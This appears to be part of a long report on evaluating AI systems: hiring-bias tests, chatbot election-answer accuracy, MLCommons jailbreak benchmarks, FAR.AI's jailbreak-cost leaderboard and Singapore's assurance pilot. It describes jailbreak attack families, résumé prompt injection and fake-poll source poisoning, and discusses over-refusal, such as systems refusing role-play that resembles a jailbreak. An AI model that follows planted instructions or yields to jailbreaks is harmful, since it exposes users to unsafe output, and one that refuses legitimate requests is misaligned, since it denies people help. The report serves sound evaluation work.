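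The form of the test also affects the result. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models several identical applications side by side, the models always ranked them as equal and, when asked, usually recognised a fairness test. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, but they do make the comparison useless. The order of the résumés can also outweigh the effect of a name. In *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), two of four models chose the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first.

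### What an attack scan would report

If the bank ran a scan like garak's résumé probe and none of the planted instructions worked, the attack success rate would be zero, but the tool could still invite 62 percent of one group and 56 percent of the other. Those applicants hid no instructions in their résumés, and they can't see how the tool would have treated the same résumé under another name.

A better evaluator wouldn't fix this if it still judged one answer at a time. The testers have to create the second copy of each résumé and record which answers belong together.

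Roy and colleagues tested the same four models for both prompt injection and bias. Once the prompt warned that résumés were untrusted, GPT-oss-120b followed none of the instructions planted in them. In the caste test, the researchers found no overall difference between surnames from groups that India's constitution protects against caste discrimination and other surnames. GPT-oss-120b did score one résumé 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar", which has a protected group's surname, and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy", but some pairs differed in the opposite direction, so this gap isn't proof of bias. Nemotron-3-Ultra often obeyed planted instructions despite the warning, and in a separate test with US names it was the only model whose scores differed significantly between groups defined by race and sex.

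### Equal selection rates or equal error rates

In a paired test the two applicants are equally qualified by construction. Real applicants aren't, and two common measures of fairness can then conflict.

Suppose 500 people with local-sounding names and 500 with foreign-sounding names apply to the bank. Of these, 350 applicants with local-sounding names and 300 with foreign-sounding names are qualified. The tool invites 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 20 percent of the unqualified ones in both groups.

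| | Local-sounding names | Foreign-sounding names |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants invited | 280 of 350 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants invited | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All applicants invited | 310 of 500 (62%) | 280 of 500 (56%) |

The groups have equal error rates but different selection rates. These are the same percentages as in the paired test, where only the name could have caused the gap, but here the groups differ in how many members are qualified.

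The bank could equalise the selection rates by inviting 30 more people with foreign-sounding names. If all 30 are qualified, it now invites 90 percent of the qualified applicants in that group and 80 percent in the other. If none are, it invites 35 percent of the unqualified applicants in that group and 20 percent in the other. Either way the error rates are no longer equal. In general, when the error rates are equal:

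gap in selection rates = (share of qualified invited − share of unqualified invited) × gap in share qualified

In this example, the gap is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.06. It is zero only if the groups are equally qualified, or if the tool is useless because it is as likely to invite an unqualified applicant as a qualified one.

People who favour equal error rates argue that a qualified applicant should have the same chance whichever group she belongs to, but somebody has to decide who is qualified. Suppose the bank relies on past managers' ratings, and these wrongly marked 50 of the foreign-named applicants as unqualified. If the tool invited 10 of those 50, it actually invited 250 of 350 qualified applicants in that group, or 71 percent, against 80 percent in the other. The tool would still have passed the test for equal error rates, because the test used the managers' mistaken ratings.

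Selection rates don't depend on those ratings, and they can reveal a harmful criterion that a paired test misses. If the tool marks down career breaks, both copies of a résumé lose the same points, so the paired gap is zero even if far more women than men have taken a break. But a bank that forces the rates to match may have to treat two equally good applicants differently because of their group, which the paired test counts as bias.

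Disability makes the choice even harder because, as Wang and colleagues point out, US disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation, not merely identical treatment. A tool would pass a paired test if it gave the same score to two résumés that differ only in whether they mention a disability. It might still be unfair if it marks both down for an employment gap that the disability explains.

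## Chatbots answering voters: measuring false answers in ordinary use

A tester who knows the voting rules can often tell from one answer that a chatbot is wrong, whereas proving that a hiring tool is biased takes hundreds of pairs of résumés. The rules are definite, but they differ between states and often between counties, and may change from one election to the next. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies disinformation, lists these as reasons to test chatbots on voting rules.

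Many Americans put such questions to chatbots before the midterm elections of November 2026. The share of US adults who use chatbots had risen from a third in 2024 to about half by June, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*. On Election Day, more than 5 percent of US conversations with Anthropic's Claude were about elections or voting, and most of these users wanted information, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Misuse was rare. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting and about 0.002 percent broke its rules on election integrity. That is roughly 250 election conversations for each violation, but the ratio is imprecise because it rests on only about five violations.

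### The test of seven chatbots

Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to test ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports the interim results. The main questions were Google's top autocomplete suggestions for 63 close races, which the researchers sent to the chatbots word for word. By late October they had 151,872 answers about voting rules, candidates, policies and likely winners.

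Autocomplete is a good source of questions because it reflects what people search for. But it is an imperfect sample of what they ask a chatbot, since they may write more there, mention their own circumstances and ask follow-up questions.

In a sample from October, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics stated a fact that was inaccurate or outdated. The rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. If all seven chatbots supplied equal numbers of answers, the other four averaged about 7 percent. Across the whole sample, 5.9 percent of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

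Gardner doesn't give the size of the October sample or say whether people or a model graded it, and she left the full methodology for a final report. With 100 answers per chatbot, Claude's true error rate could be anywhere from about 24 to 43 percent. The difference between its error rate and Copilot's could easily be chance, but the difference between Claude's and ChatGPT's probably would not be. With 400 answers per chatbot, as ISD collected from each of six models in its own test, the range would narrow to about 29 to 38 percent, and the difference between Claude and Copilot would probably be real. Errors probably come in clusters, because one changed deadline can make every answer about that state wrong.

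### Testing a model or testing a product

These rates also depend on whether testers question the chatbot through its public website or app, or through a developer interface, which lets other software send text to the model. The public product adds its own instructions, web search, filters and links to official sites, so it can score differently from the model on the same questions. Gardner doesn't say which route the researchers used for each chatbot.

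In mid-October 2026 Anthropic announced one such addition, official voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, according to *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude...* (2026) in The News International. ChatGPT had a similar link by 20 October, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Answers from early and late October may therefore have come from different versions of the same product.

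Testers could measure how much the route matters by sending the same 300 questions through the developer interface and the website on the same day and counting the disagreements, as with the pairs of résumés. If 45 questions got a wrong answer only through the developer interface and 15 only on the website, the product's safeguards would be helping. If the counts were 30 and 30, the safeguards would be making no measurable difference overall.

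Developers have disputed test results on these grounds. In 2024 Meta complained that Llama 2 was a model for developers, not the tool the public would use for election questions, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information*. The complaint is fair when a headline uses the results to warn voters, but the results still matter to a company like the bank, which rents a model through the developer interface and has only the safeguards it builds itself. Singapore's accuracy tests avoid the dispute by testing deployed applications.

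### Three ways for an answer to be false

"Hallucination" covers several failures that need different checks, although OWASP groups them all under knowledge risk. An answer can contradict the facts, lack support in the page the chatbot retrieved, or be once true but now out of date.

Take an imaginary state whose registration deadline is 19 October. Until last year it was 5 October.

| Chatbot's answer | Retrieved page | True now? | Supported by the page? |
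|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October | Gives 19 October | Yes | Yes |
| 26 October | Gives 19 October | No | No |
| 5 October | Last year's page, gives 5 October | No, out of date | Yes |
| 19 October | Gives no date | Yes | No |

The grader needs the state's current rules to check whether an answer is true and the retrieved page to check whether it is supported, so the testers have to save that page along with the answer. Identifying an outdated answer also requires the old rules. A test that checks only support would pass an answer that gives last year's deadline and fail the correct answer in the last row. Failing the correct answer is harsh but defensible, because a model that guessed correctly may guess wrongly the next time.

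Some errors also do more harm than others. A voter who believes the deadline is 26 October misses the real one, while a voter who believes it is 5 October may register early, or may give up on 10 October with nine days left. This may explain why only some of the errors in Gardner's sample could have misled a voter about what to do.

### What retrieval does to the error rate

A model's training ends well before polling day, so current information about a race has to come from web pages, as Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) explain in *Inside AI's election news diet*. In 2024, Anthropic used a pop-up to send Claude's users to a voting site because, it said, its model wasn't trained often enough to provide real-time election information (Proof News, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*).

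Retrieval corrects a chatbot's outdated knowledge but makes its answers depend on the pages it finds. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 questions concern rules that have changed since training. Without retrieval, the model gets all 200 wrong, plus 5 percent of the other 800, for a total of 240 errors. With retrieval, if the model always follows the page it finds and one page in ten is wrong, the total drops to 100. But errors about rules that haven't changed double from 40 to 80, and a tester who looked only at the total would miss this increase.

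For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides, using addresses in every US county. Many errors came from cited websites that were wrong and seemed to be partly AI-generated. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate seat that wasn't on the ballot, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The partnerships for official data didn't prevent these errors, perhaps because a chatbot with access to a good source can still use a bad one.

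### How the definition of an error changes the rate

Another 2026 test helps show how much the result depends on the grading. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, some on elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner, voting logistics | Inaccurate or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |
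| Gardner, all questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Gardner, all questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| Forum AI, elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, elections | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The tests used different questions and chatbots, so the table can't show which test is right. Within each test, a broader definition of failure at least doubled the failure rate.

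When one error is enough to fail an answer, longer answers are more likely to fail. If each claim has a 96 percent chance of being right, an answer with one claim fails 4 percent of the time, and one with ten independent claims fails 34 percent (1 − 0.96¹⁰). A chatbot that explains more will therefore look less accurate unless the testers also report errors per claim.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A chatbot's false answer can also cost the company money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to look for flights after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline didn't allow. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal set out these facts in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

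The tribunal found that the airline owed a duty of care to the chatbot's users and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, as Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. No one had attacked the chatbot. The case was a small claim, and the chatbot, which dates from 2022, may well not have used a large language model, but the tribunal's reasoning about care doesn't depend on the technology.

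According to the law firm Lerners, the chatbot's message linked to the page with the correct policy, but Moffatt didn't open it. Checking the answer against the linked page would have caught the contradiction. The case also shows that a false answer can do harm even when it cites a correct source.

### Wrong answers and declined questions

A chatbot can lower its error rate by declining to answer. Here are three imaginary chatbots that each receive the same 1,000 voting questions:

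| | Always answers | Declines when unsure | Declines most questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 860 | 740 | 196 |
| Wrong | 140 | 60 | 4 |
| Declined | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| Error rate (wrong ÷ answers given) | 14% | 7.5% | 2% |
| Abstention rate (declined ÷ all questions) | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The chatbot with the lowest error rate helps fewer than 200 people in 1,000, so testers have to report how often a chatbot helps people as well as its error rate.

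Which chatbot is best depends on how bad a wrong answer is. One way to decide is to subtract a penalty for each error:

score = correct answers − k × wrong answers

Here k is the number of correct answers needed to make up for one wrong one, and a declined question scores zero. If k is 1, the chatbot that always answers scores 720 and the one that declines when unsure scores 680. If k is 3, they score 440 and 560. They tie at k = 1.5. The most cautious chatbot scores highest only if k is above about 9.7. Values that high might suit questions about drug doses.

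By the same rule, a chatbot should answer only when p, its chance of being right, is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). If k is 3, the threshold is 75 percent. Applying the rule requires a decent estimate of p, and models are sometimes confident in wrong answers. Declining is also less harmful to the voter if the chatbot sends her to the right official page, as Claude's pop-up was meant to do.

In the nonprofit's test, 32 percent of the voting questions asked in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. A chatbot could therefore appear more accurate in Spanish only because it answers fewer questions. Referrals to official sites are also less useful in Spanish, since only 15 percent of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish.

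Abstention complicates the main figure too. If 14 of every 100 questions get no answer, and the 13.9 percent is a share of all 100, then about 16 percent of the answers given were wrong. Chatbots can also omit information when they do answer. The chatbots in the Post's test failed to name the congressional district for an address 48 percent of the time, and a count of false statements would miss those failures.

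### When the source is poisoned

On 20 October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been fabricating survey data. By then its numbers had reached several well-known poll aggregators, and the chatbots had picked them up there. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) counts 869 answers that quoted a Wedgewood poll, in 15 of the 63 races. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 such answers presented the fake poll as the latest survey, and none that the researchers reviewed questioned the pollster.

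Most of these answers would have passed a check against their sources, since the polling sites did list the figures. Before the firm's admission, they would also have passed a check for factual accuracy, because a grader would probably have looked up the same sites.

The chatbots also rank differently on fake polls than on voting rules. Copilot repeated the fake polls 298 times, ChatGPT 258, Claude 147 and Gemini 13. ChatGPT did much better than Claude on voting logistics but worse on fake polls, so a chatbot's error rate on voting rules is a poor guide to how likely it is to repeat a fabricated source.

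Whether this was an attack is debatable. Someone fabricated the data on purpose, but nothing suggests that the chatbots were the target. The polls also contained no instructions for a model, so a prompt-injection filter would have had nothing to detect. Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by intent, so under their definition the classification depends on what the firm meant to do, which can't be determined from the chatbots' answers.

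When a chatbot gives a voter a false closing time for a polling place, the answer alone doesn't reveal the cause. The model may have made the time up, the county may have mistyped it, the page may be two years old, or somebody may have published it to keep people from voting. An evaluation can count these answers, but to find the cause, investigators need to know which pages the chatbot retrieved, who published them and when they changed. In a scan that uses a planted false page, the testers already know the cause.

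Such a scan should include obscure subjects. ISD's earlier research found that hostile actors can influence chatbots by targeting subjects on which authoritative information is scarce. Anthropic found that, in the midterms, people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. Those votes probably have the fewest reliable pages about them, so a planted page would have little competition.

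## The MLCommons benchmarks: the same hazards with and without an attack

A chatbot's false answer rarely shows whether an attacker helped cause it. MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers that develops shared tests for AI, avoids this problem by running the attacks itself. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a system harmful requests in plain words. Its jailbreak benchmark rewrites such requests as attacks, sends them to the same system and scores the answers by the same rule. The difference between the two scores should measure the effect of the attacks.

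### How AILuminate grades a system

AILuminate covers twelve categories of hazard. Some are physical, such as violent crime, suicide and weapons of mass destruction. Others are non-physical, such as hate, defamation and breaches of privacy, and a few depend on context, such as medical advice without the proper cautions. MLCommons has more than 24,000 test prompts for each supported language. It publishes half for practice and keeps the rest private for official tests, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the official prompts.

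Each test consists of one message and one answer, so MLCommons leaves out bias, which it considers a hazard that appears over longer or repeated interactions. The résumé studies point to a related difficulty, which is that a tester has to compare answers to find bias.

The prompts imitate two kinds of user, one who is naive and one who knows the subject and asks explicitly. Every prompt presents a hazard, so neither user resembles a typical customer of the bank, although *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the plain prompts as representing normal, non-adversarial use. Suppose the bank's assistant gives unsafe answers to 5 percent of these prompts. If one real message in 10,000 raises such a hazard, the bank should expect one unsafe answer in 200,000 messages, not one in 20.

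An ensemble of safety classifiers and language models labels each answer safe or unsafe, and people check some of the labels. MLCommons tuned the ensemble to avoid labeling unsafe answers as safe, so it also flags more safe answers as unsafe. This is reasonable for a safety test, though it makes systems look somewhat worse than they are.

The grades compare a system with a reference system:

| Grade | Unsafe answers |
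|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 percent of all answers |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times that rate |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times |
| Poor | More than 3 times |

Only the top grade has a fixed standard, and the rest are set relative to the reference system. If the reference system gives 4 percent unsafe answers, a system with 5 percent is Good and one with 13 percent is Poor. If MLCommons replaced the reference with a system that gave 2 percent, the system with 5 percent would drop to Fair without having changed.

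### What the hate score measures

AILuminate measures toxicity mainly through its hate category, which covers answers that demean people because of traits such as race or religion. The evaluator reads the prompt and the answer together. For a prompt that asks for a joke about how stupid immigrants are, it marks the answer as a violation if the model wrote the joke, and as safe if the model refused or explained what is wrong with the stereotype. The hate score is the share of safe answers.

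Like garak's toxicity probes, this test checks whether a model produces toxic text when asked to. The bank still needs a sample of real questions to learn how often its assistant insults customers who only ask about fees.

### The jailbreak benchmark of October 2025

MLCommons released version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark as a draft on 15 October 2025. Goel and colleagues took 1,200 prompts from AILuminate's public practice set and sent them to 39 text models. They then turned each prompt into several template-based and encoding-based attacks and repeated the test. They left out optimization-based attacks, which take more computing power.

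A single language model replaced AILuminate's jury, partly because some members couldn't process the longest attack prompts. It scored both rounds. Along with each answer, it received the original plain request, which showed what a disguised prompt had asked for.

The main result is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe-answer rate with plain prompts − safe-answer rate under attack

| Hazard | Safe, plain prompts | Safe, under attack | Gap in points |
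|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9% | 56.4% | 23.5 |
| Violent crimes | 75.2% | 55.9% | 19.3 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.9% | 58.7% | 15.3 |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 |
| All twelve hazards | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 |

Every model gave fewer safe answers under attack, and 35 of the 39 received a lower grade. Six of those fell by two grades. For hate, the share of unsafe answers more than tripled, from 11 to 37 percent. (MLCommons' FAQ on the benchmark calls the average fall a reduction of "19.81%", but MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* correctly gives it in percentage points. In relative terms, the models lost about a quarter of their safe answers.)

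Goel and colleagues also tested five models that accept images. The danger in each prompt is apparent only from the picture and text together, as when someone shows a bottle of bleach and asks "Should I drink this?" Under attack, the safe-answer rate fell 25.3 points, from 83.3 to 58.0 percent. The drop was largest for suicide and self-harm, at 29.9 points, and smallest for violent crimes, at 13.6. The evidence is much weaker than for text because it comes from only five models and two attacks. One of the attacks always worked on one model and never on another.

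The text attacks also varied widely in their effects. All but one cut at least one model's safe-answer rate by more than 30 points, yet nearly every attack also made at least one model safer. The benchmark gives each attack equal weight, which hides what a well-informed attacker could do. Suppose a model gives safe answers 90 percent of the time, nine attacks have no effect on it, and a tenth lowers the rate to 30 percent. The average under attack is 84 percent, so the gap is only 6 points, even though an attacker who knows about the tenth attack would get unsafe answers 70 percent of the time.

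Goel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and they don't present the grades as an assessment of risk.

### Why the gap can't stand alone

Here are two imaginary systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe with plain prompts | 95% | 60% |
| Safe under attack | 75% | 58% |
| Resilience gap | 20 points | 2 points |
| Unsafe answers per 1,000 plain prompts | 50 | 400 |
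| Unsafe answers per 1,000 attacks | 250 | 420 |

System B's resilience gap is one tenth the size of System A's, but B performs worse both with and without an attack. Attacks add little because anyone can get unsafe answers from B just by asking. A buyer who ranked systems by resilience gap would therefore choose the less safe system.

The gap is also misleading in the real results. Sexual content had by far the smallest gap of the twelve hazards, but it also had the lowest safe-answer rate both with and without an attack. Hate had the largest gap, but its safe-answer rate under attack was still above average.

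If a share *a* of the harmful requests are attacks and the rest are plain, the overall rate of unsafe answers is:

unsafe rate = (1 − a) × unsafe rate with plain prompts + a × unsafe rate under attack

For System A this is 5 + 20a percent, and for System B it is 40 + 2a percent. A is better whatever the mix. The choice is harder between A and a System C that is 90 percent safe with plain prompts and 88 percent safe under attack. C's unsafe rate is 10 + 2a percent, so it does better than A once attacks make up more than about 28 percent of harmful requests. (A buyer who fears one catastrophic answer more than many mild ones might choose C anyway.)

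The developer can still use the gap to decide what to repair. System A needs protection against disguised requests, while System B first needs to refuse undisguised ones.

### How much of the gap comes from the evaluator?

Goel and colleagues compared five candidate evaluators on 921 labelled items. One missed 11 percent of the unsafe answers but flagged 76 percent of the safe ones. Another almost never flagged a safe answer but missed 85 percent of the unsafe ones. They chose one that missed 17.1 percent of the unsafe answers and flagged 29.7 percent of the safe ones.

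These error rates can't apply to the answers to plain prompts. An evaluator that flags 29.7 percent of safe answers as unsafe would report at least that share of unsafe answers for any system, even a perfectly safe one, but the average for plain prompts was only 20.1 percent. Goel and colleagues probably measured the errors on attack prompts, and the evaluator probably raises fewer false alarms on plain ones. In the test with images, where they did measure errors on plain prompts, the false alarm rate was 9.0 percent.

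Using the same evaluator for both rounds therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose that attacks have no effect at all, and that 15 percent of answers are unsafe in both rounds. The evaluator misses 17 percent of these each time, but wrongly flags 9 percent of the safe answers in the plain round and 30 percent in the attack round. It would report:

- plain prompts: 0.15 × 0.83 + 0.85 × 0.09 = 20 percent unsafe
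- under attack: 0.15 × 0.83 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 38 percent unsafe

That is a gap of 18 points, close to the published 19.8, without any successful attacks. This is a worst case, not an estimate, since plenty of other evidence shows that jailbreaks work. But it makes the size of the gap in version 0.5 very uncertain, even though the models' answers probably did get worse.

### The taxonomy of February 2026

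MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026. That February it instead released version 0.7, a classification of attacks with no scores, which it said was "not a Benchmark release" (MLCommons, 2026). The accompanying paper, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), explains that nobody had yet checked how reliable the evaluator was for each type of attack, so scores might have reflected the evaluator's blind spots.

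The paper separates hazards from attacks. A hazard is a kind of harm, such as hate, and an attack is a method of causing it. Any attack can be used for many hazards, so a tester can combine the two lists into a grid and see which attacks work for which hazards. The taxonomy has four families of attack, called perturbation, encoding abuse, overt carriers, and composition and ordering. These divide into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms.

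Every attack has to fit exactly one mechanism. Attack success rates depend on which attacks are used, so fixed categories let testers check whether a better score comes only from a change in the mix of attacks.

However, the rule leads Maple, Tapwal and colleagues to leave out prompts that mix several methods when none dominates, and a real attacker has good reason to mix methods.

### Version 1.0

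Maple, Yucel and colleagues published *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* in October 2026. They tested fewer systems than Goel and colleagues did but controlled more of the process. They chose attacks from all eight categories of the taxonomy and used several language models as evaluators, which they calibrated against human labels.

| | Version 0.5, text | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 39, anonymous | 8, with individual grades and gaps |
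| Hazards | 12 | 11 (no specialized advice) |
| Plain prompts | 1,200 | 264 |
| Unsafe with plain prompts | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| Unsafe under attack | 39.9% | 18.7% |
| Resilience gap | 19.8 points | 7.6 points |

The smaller gap doesn't show that models became more resistant in a year, because the systems, prompts, attacks and evaluators all changed.

The average also hides a difference between small and large systems. The three smaller systems, with at most 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), had a mean gap of about 21 points. If each system counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged a gap of about zero. Three of those five had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues call the difference tentative, which is appropriate with only eight systems.

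A negative gap can have several causes. The system may have learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse it, regardless of what the prompt asks for. It may also fail to understand the disguised request; a model that can't decode Base64 will reply with harmless nonsense and score as safe, though it has no defence. Or the evaluator may have misjudged the answers.

The first cause creates a problem for users, because a system that refuses anything that looks like a jailbreak may also refuse a novelist who wants help with a role-play, and the benchmark would not count that against it. Maple and colleagues therefore want people to read safety scores alongside measures of capability, "because a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that accounts for unnecessary refusals. The index combines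 the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. It also includes a test with common attacks.

Attacks increased unsafe answers most for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons in version 1.0, and for hate in version 0.5. In version 1.0, systems rarely gave unsafe answers to plain prompts about child sexual exploitation or weapons, but attacks made such answers more common. A good score on plain prompts therefore does not guarantee safety under attack, even for the hazards that developers guard against most closely.

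MLCommons doesn't publish each system's results by hazard because it can't yet give them a proper margin of error. Each hazard had only 24 plain prompts, so a single answer moves a system's score on them by more than 4 points. The eleven attack versions of each prompt add less precision than eleven different prompts would, because they all ask for the same thing. The evaluators also made more errors than MLCommons wanted and tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. They couldn't reliably judge answers to one of the twelve attacks, so Maple and colleagues left it out of the results.

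### Do better safeguards stop attacks?

Sotiropoulos argued that vulnerabilities will emerge however much developers improve the model. If the strong version of this claim were true, the same attacks should succeed about equally often against well-protected and poorly protected models.

On 29 July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ranked four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to find a reliable jailbreak for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as reliable, or "universal", if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field. The testers built their attacks by recombining known components and used the same attacks on every model. MLCommons' taxonomy leaves out attacks built this way.

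Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break. FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for it, meaning an attack that worked in every field, for $58. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000.

That last figure is a lower bound. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's technical report, describes tests of 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that would work is probably below 3 in 1,000, so an attacker should expect to try more than about 330, though the actual number could be 400 or 400,000.

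A more than hundredfold spread among the four models under identical attacks is good evidence that safeguards matter. FAR.AI also says that every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use. That is plausible for the attacks it ran, but the models it compared differ in many ways besides their safeguards. The cleanest test would switch one safeguard on and off in the same model.

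The results are also consistent with the claim that attackers adapt. For some models, expert guidance multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. Claude Fable 5 held up in July, but Amazon researchers had reportedly got past its safeguards a few weeks earlier. Better safeguards clearly make known attacks harder, but a benchmark of known attacks can't show how long those safeguards will hold against someone looking for new ones.

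More recent models still differ. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In reports from November 2026, this was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who keeps trying has a fair chance of success, unless the developer notices the failed attempts and blocks the account.

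### One message or a whole conversation

Both versions of the jailbreak benchmark score one message at a time. A real user can start with innocent questions and work up to the forbidden one, or rephrase after each refusal. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues call this an important real-world threat, but they left it out because an attack that depends on the model's earlier answers is hard to classify and to repeat exactly.

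Cisco (2026) compared 15 models under single-turn and multi-turn attacks and concluded that single-turn benchmarks, including AILuminate, systematically understate the risk. It recommends manual review of any model whose results under the two kinds of attack differ by more than 15 percentage points. Cisco sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits when existing tests look inadequate. The direction of its finding is still believable, because an attacker with several turns can use the best single message or try something else. The size of the difference needs independent confirmation.

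Gray Swan's test includes both kinds of attack. The bank's customers normally have conversations with the assistant, so a single-turn score is best read as the minimum an attacker could achieve.

### Is this a security test?

MLCommons presented version 0.5 as a new standard for measuring AI security. The word "security" fits Lin and colleagues' definition, which requires an attacker, but not Red Hat's, because the harm is unsafe text both with and without an attack.

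The comparison also shows how much the choice of definition matters. If a model writes the same hateful joke after a plain request and after a jailbreak, a reader can't tell from the jokes alone which one was the security failure.

The label may mislead buyers about what the benchmark covers. Version 1.0 excludes tool-using applications, poisoned training data, multi-turn attacks and attempts to extract the system instructions. The taxonomy also excludes instructions hidden in retrieved documents. Copilot could therefore have earned the top grade while EchoLeak left its users' files exposed. Even the privacy category, which sounds closest to data theft, scores only the text of the answer.

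Some in the industry now treat jailbreaks much like security flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks modelled on CVSS. Like Anthropic's draft scale, the rating depends on what a jailbreak lets people do and how easily, so it applies the format of a security score to a different kind of harm.

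"Jailbreak resistance" describes the test more precisely, and MLCommons uses the term for the score. The bank could use that score and the plain one to choose which model to rent. It could also run the test on its finished assistant, since the method needs only a text input, and Maple and colleagues expect filters around a model to improve the result. Neither use would test whether the bank's balance tool checks who owns an account.

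## Singapore's tests of deployed applications: combining both kinds of test

An application adds documents, filters and tools to its model, so it can fail in ways that no test of the model alone would reveal. In February 2025 Singapore's regulator IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to test such applications. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed an application with 16 firms that specialise in testing AI. IMDA announced the findings on 29 May in *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025).

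Every application in the pilot had to be in use or about to be, and an outside firm had to test the whole product. The applications included Changi Airport's public chatbot, a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports and a bank's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients. The organisers didn't ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows how companies test their applications but not how safe those applications were.

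### What the companies tested

Most companies worried more about mistakes than about attackers. The AI Verify Foundation counts 15 applications under inaccuracy, and nine each under unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use, such as those on investment advice. It counts five under unfair bias, and only three each under security and improper disclosure of data. (Some companies gave a risk high priority but didn't test it during the pilot.)

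The foundation attributes the focus on accuracy to the applications' tasks, mostly summarising documents, searching them or extracting data. Twelve of the 17 also served only the organisation's own staff, which may have made attacks seem unlikely, although EchoLeak affected an assistant that was also for office staff.

Testers used ready-made benchmarks on only five applications, mainly for general risks such as toxic content. No public benchmark covers a company's own documents, so testers usually had to write questions for each application. Thirteen of the 17 teams had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Five had problems with confidentiality or security rules, four couldn't see enough of what happened inside the application, and three couldn't get repeatable results.

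Human reviewers and language models each scored answers for 13 or 14 of the applications, often together. Most tests used a few hundred cases and took 50 to 100 hours of work.

A few hundred cases are unlikely to reveal rare failures. To be 99.99 percent confident of seeing at least one failure that occurs 0.01 percent of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts. A guest article in the foundation's report puts the number at about 10,000, but that many prompts give only a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). The mistake matters because IMDA repeats the 10,000 figure in its guidance to companies.

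### A money-laundering assistant: accuracy

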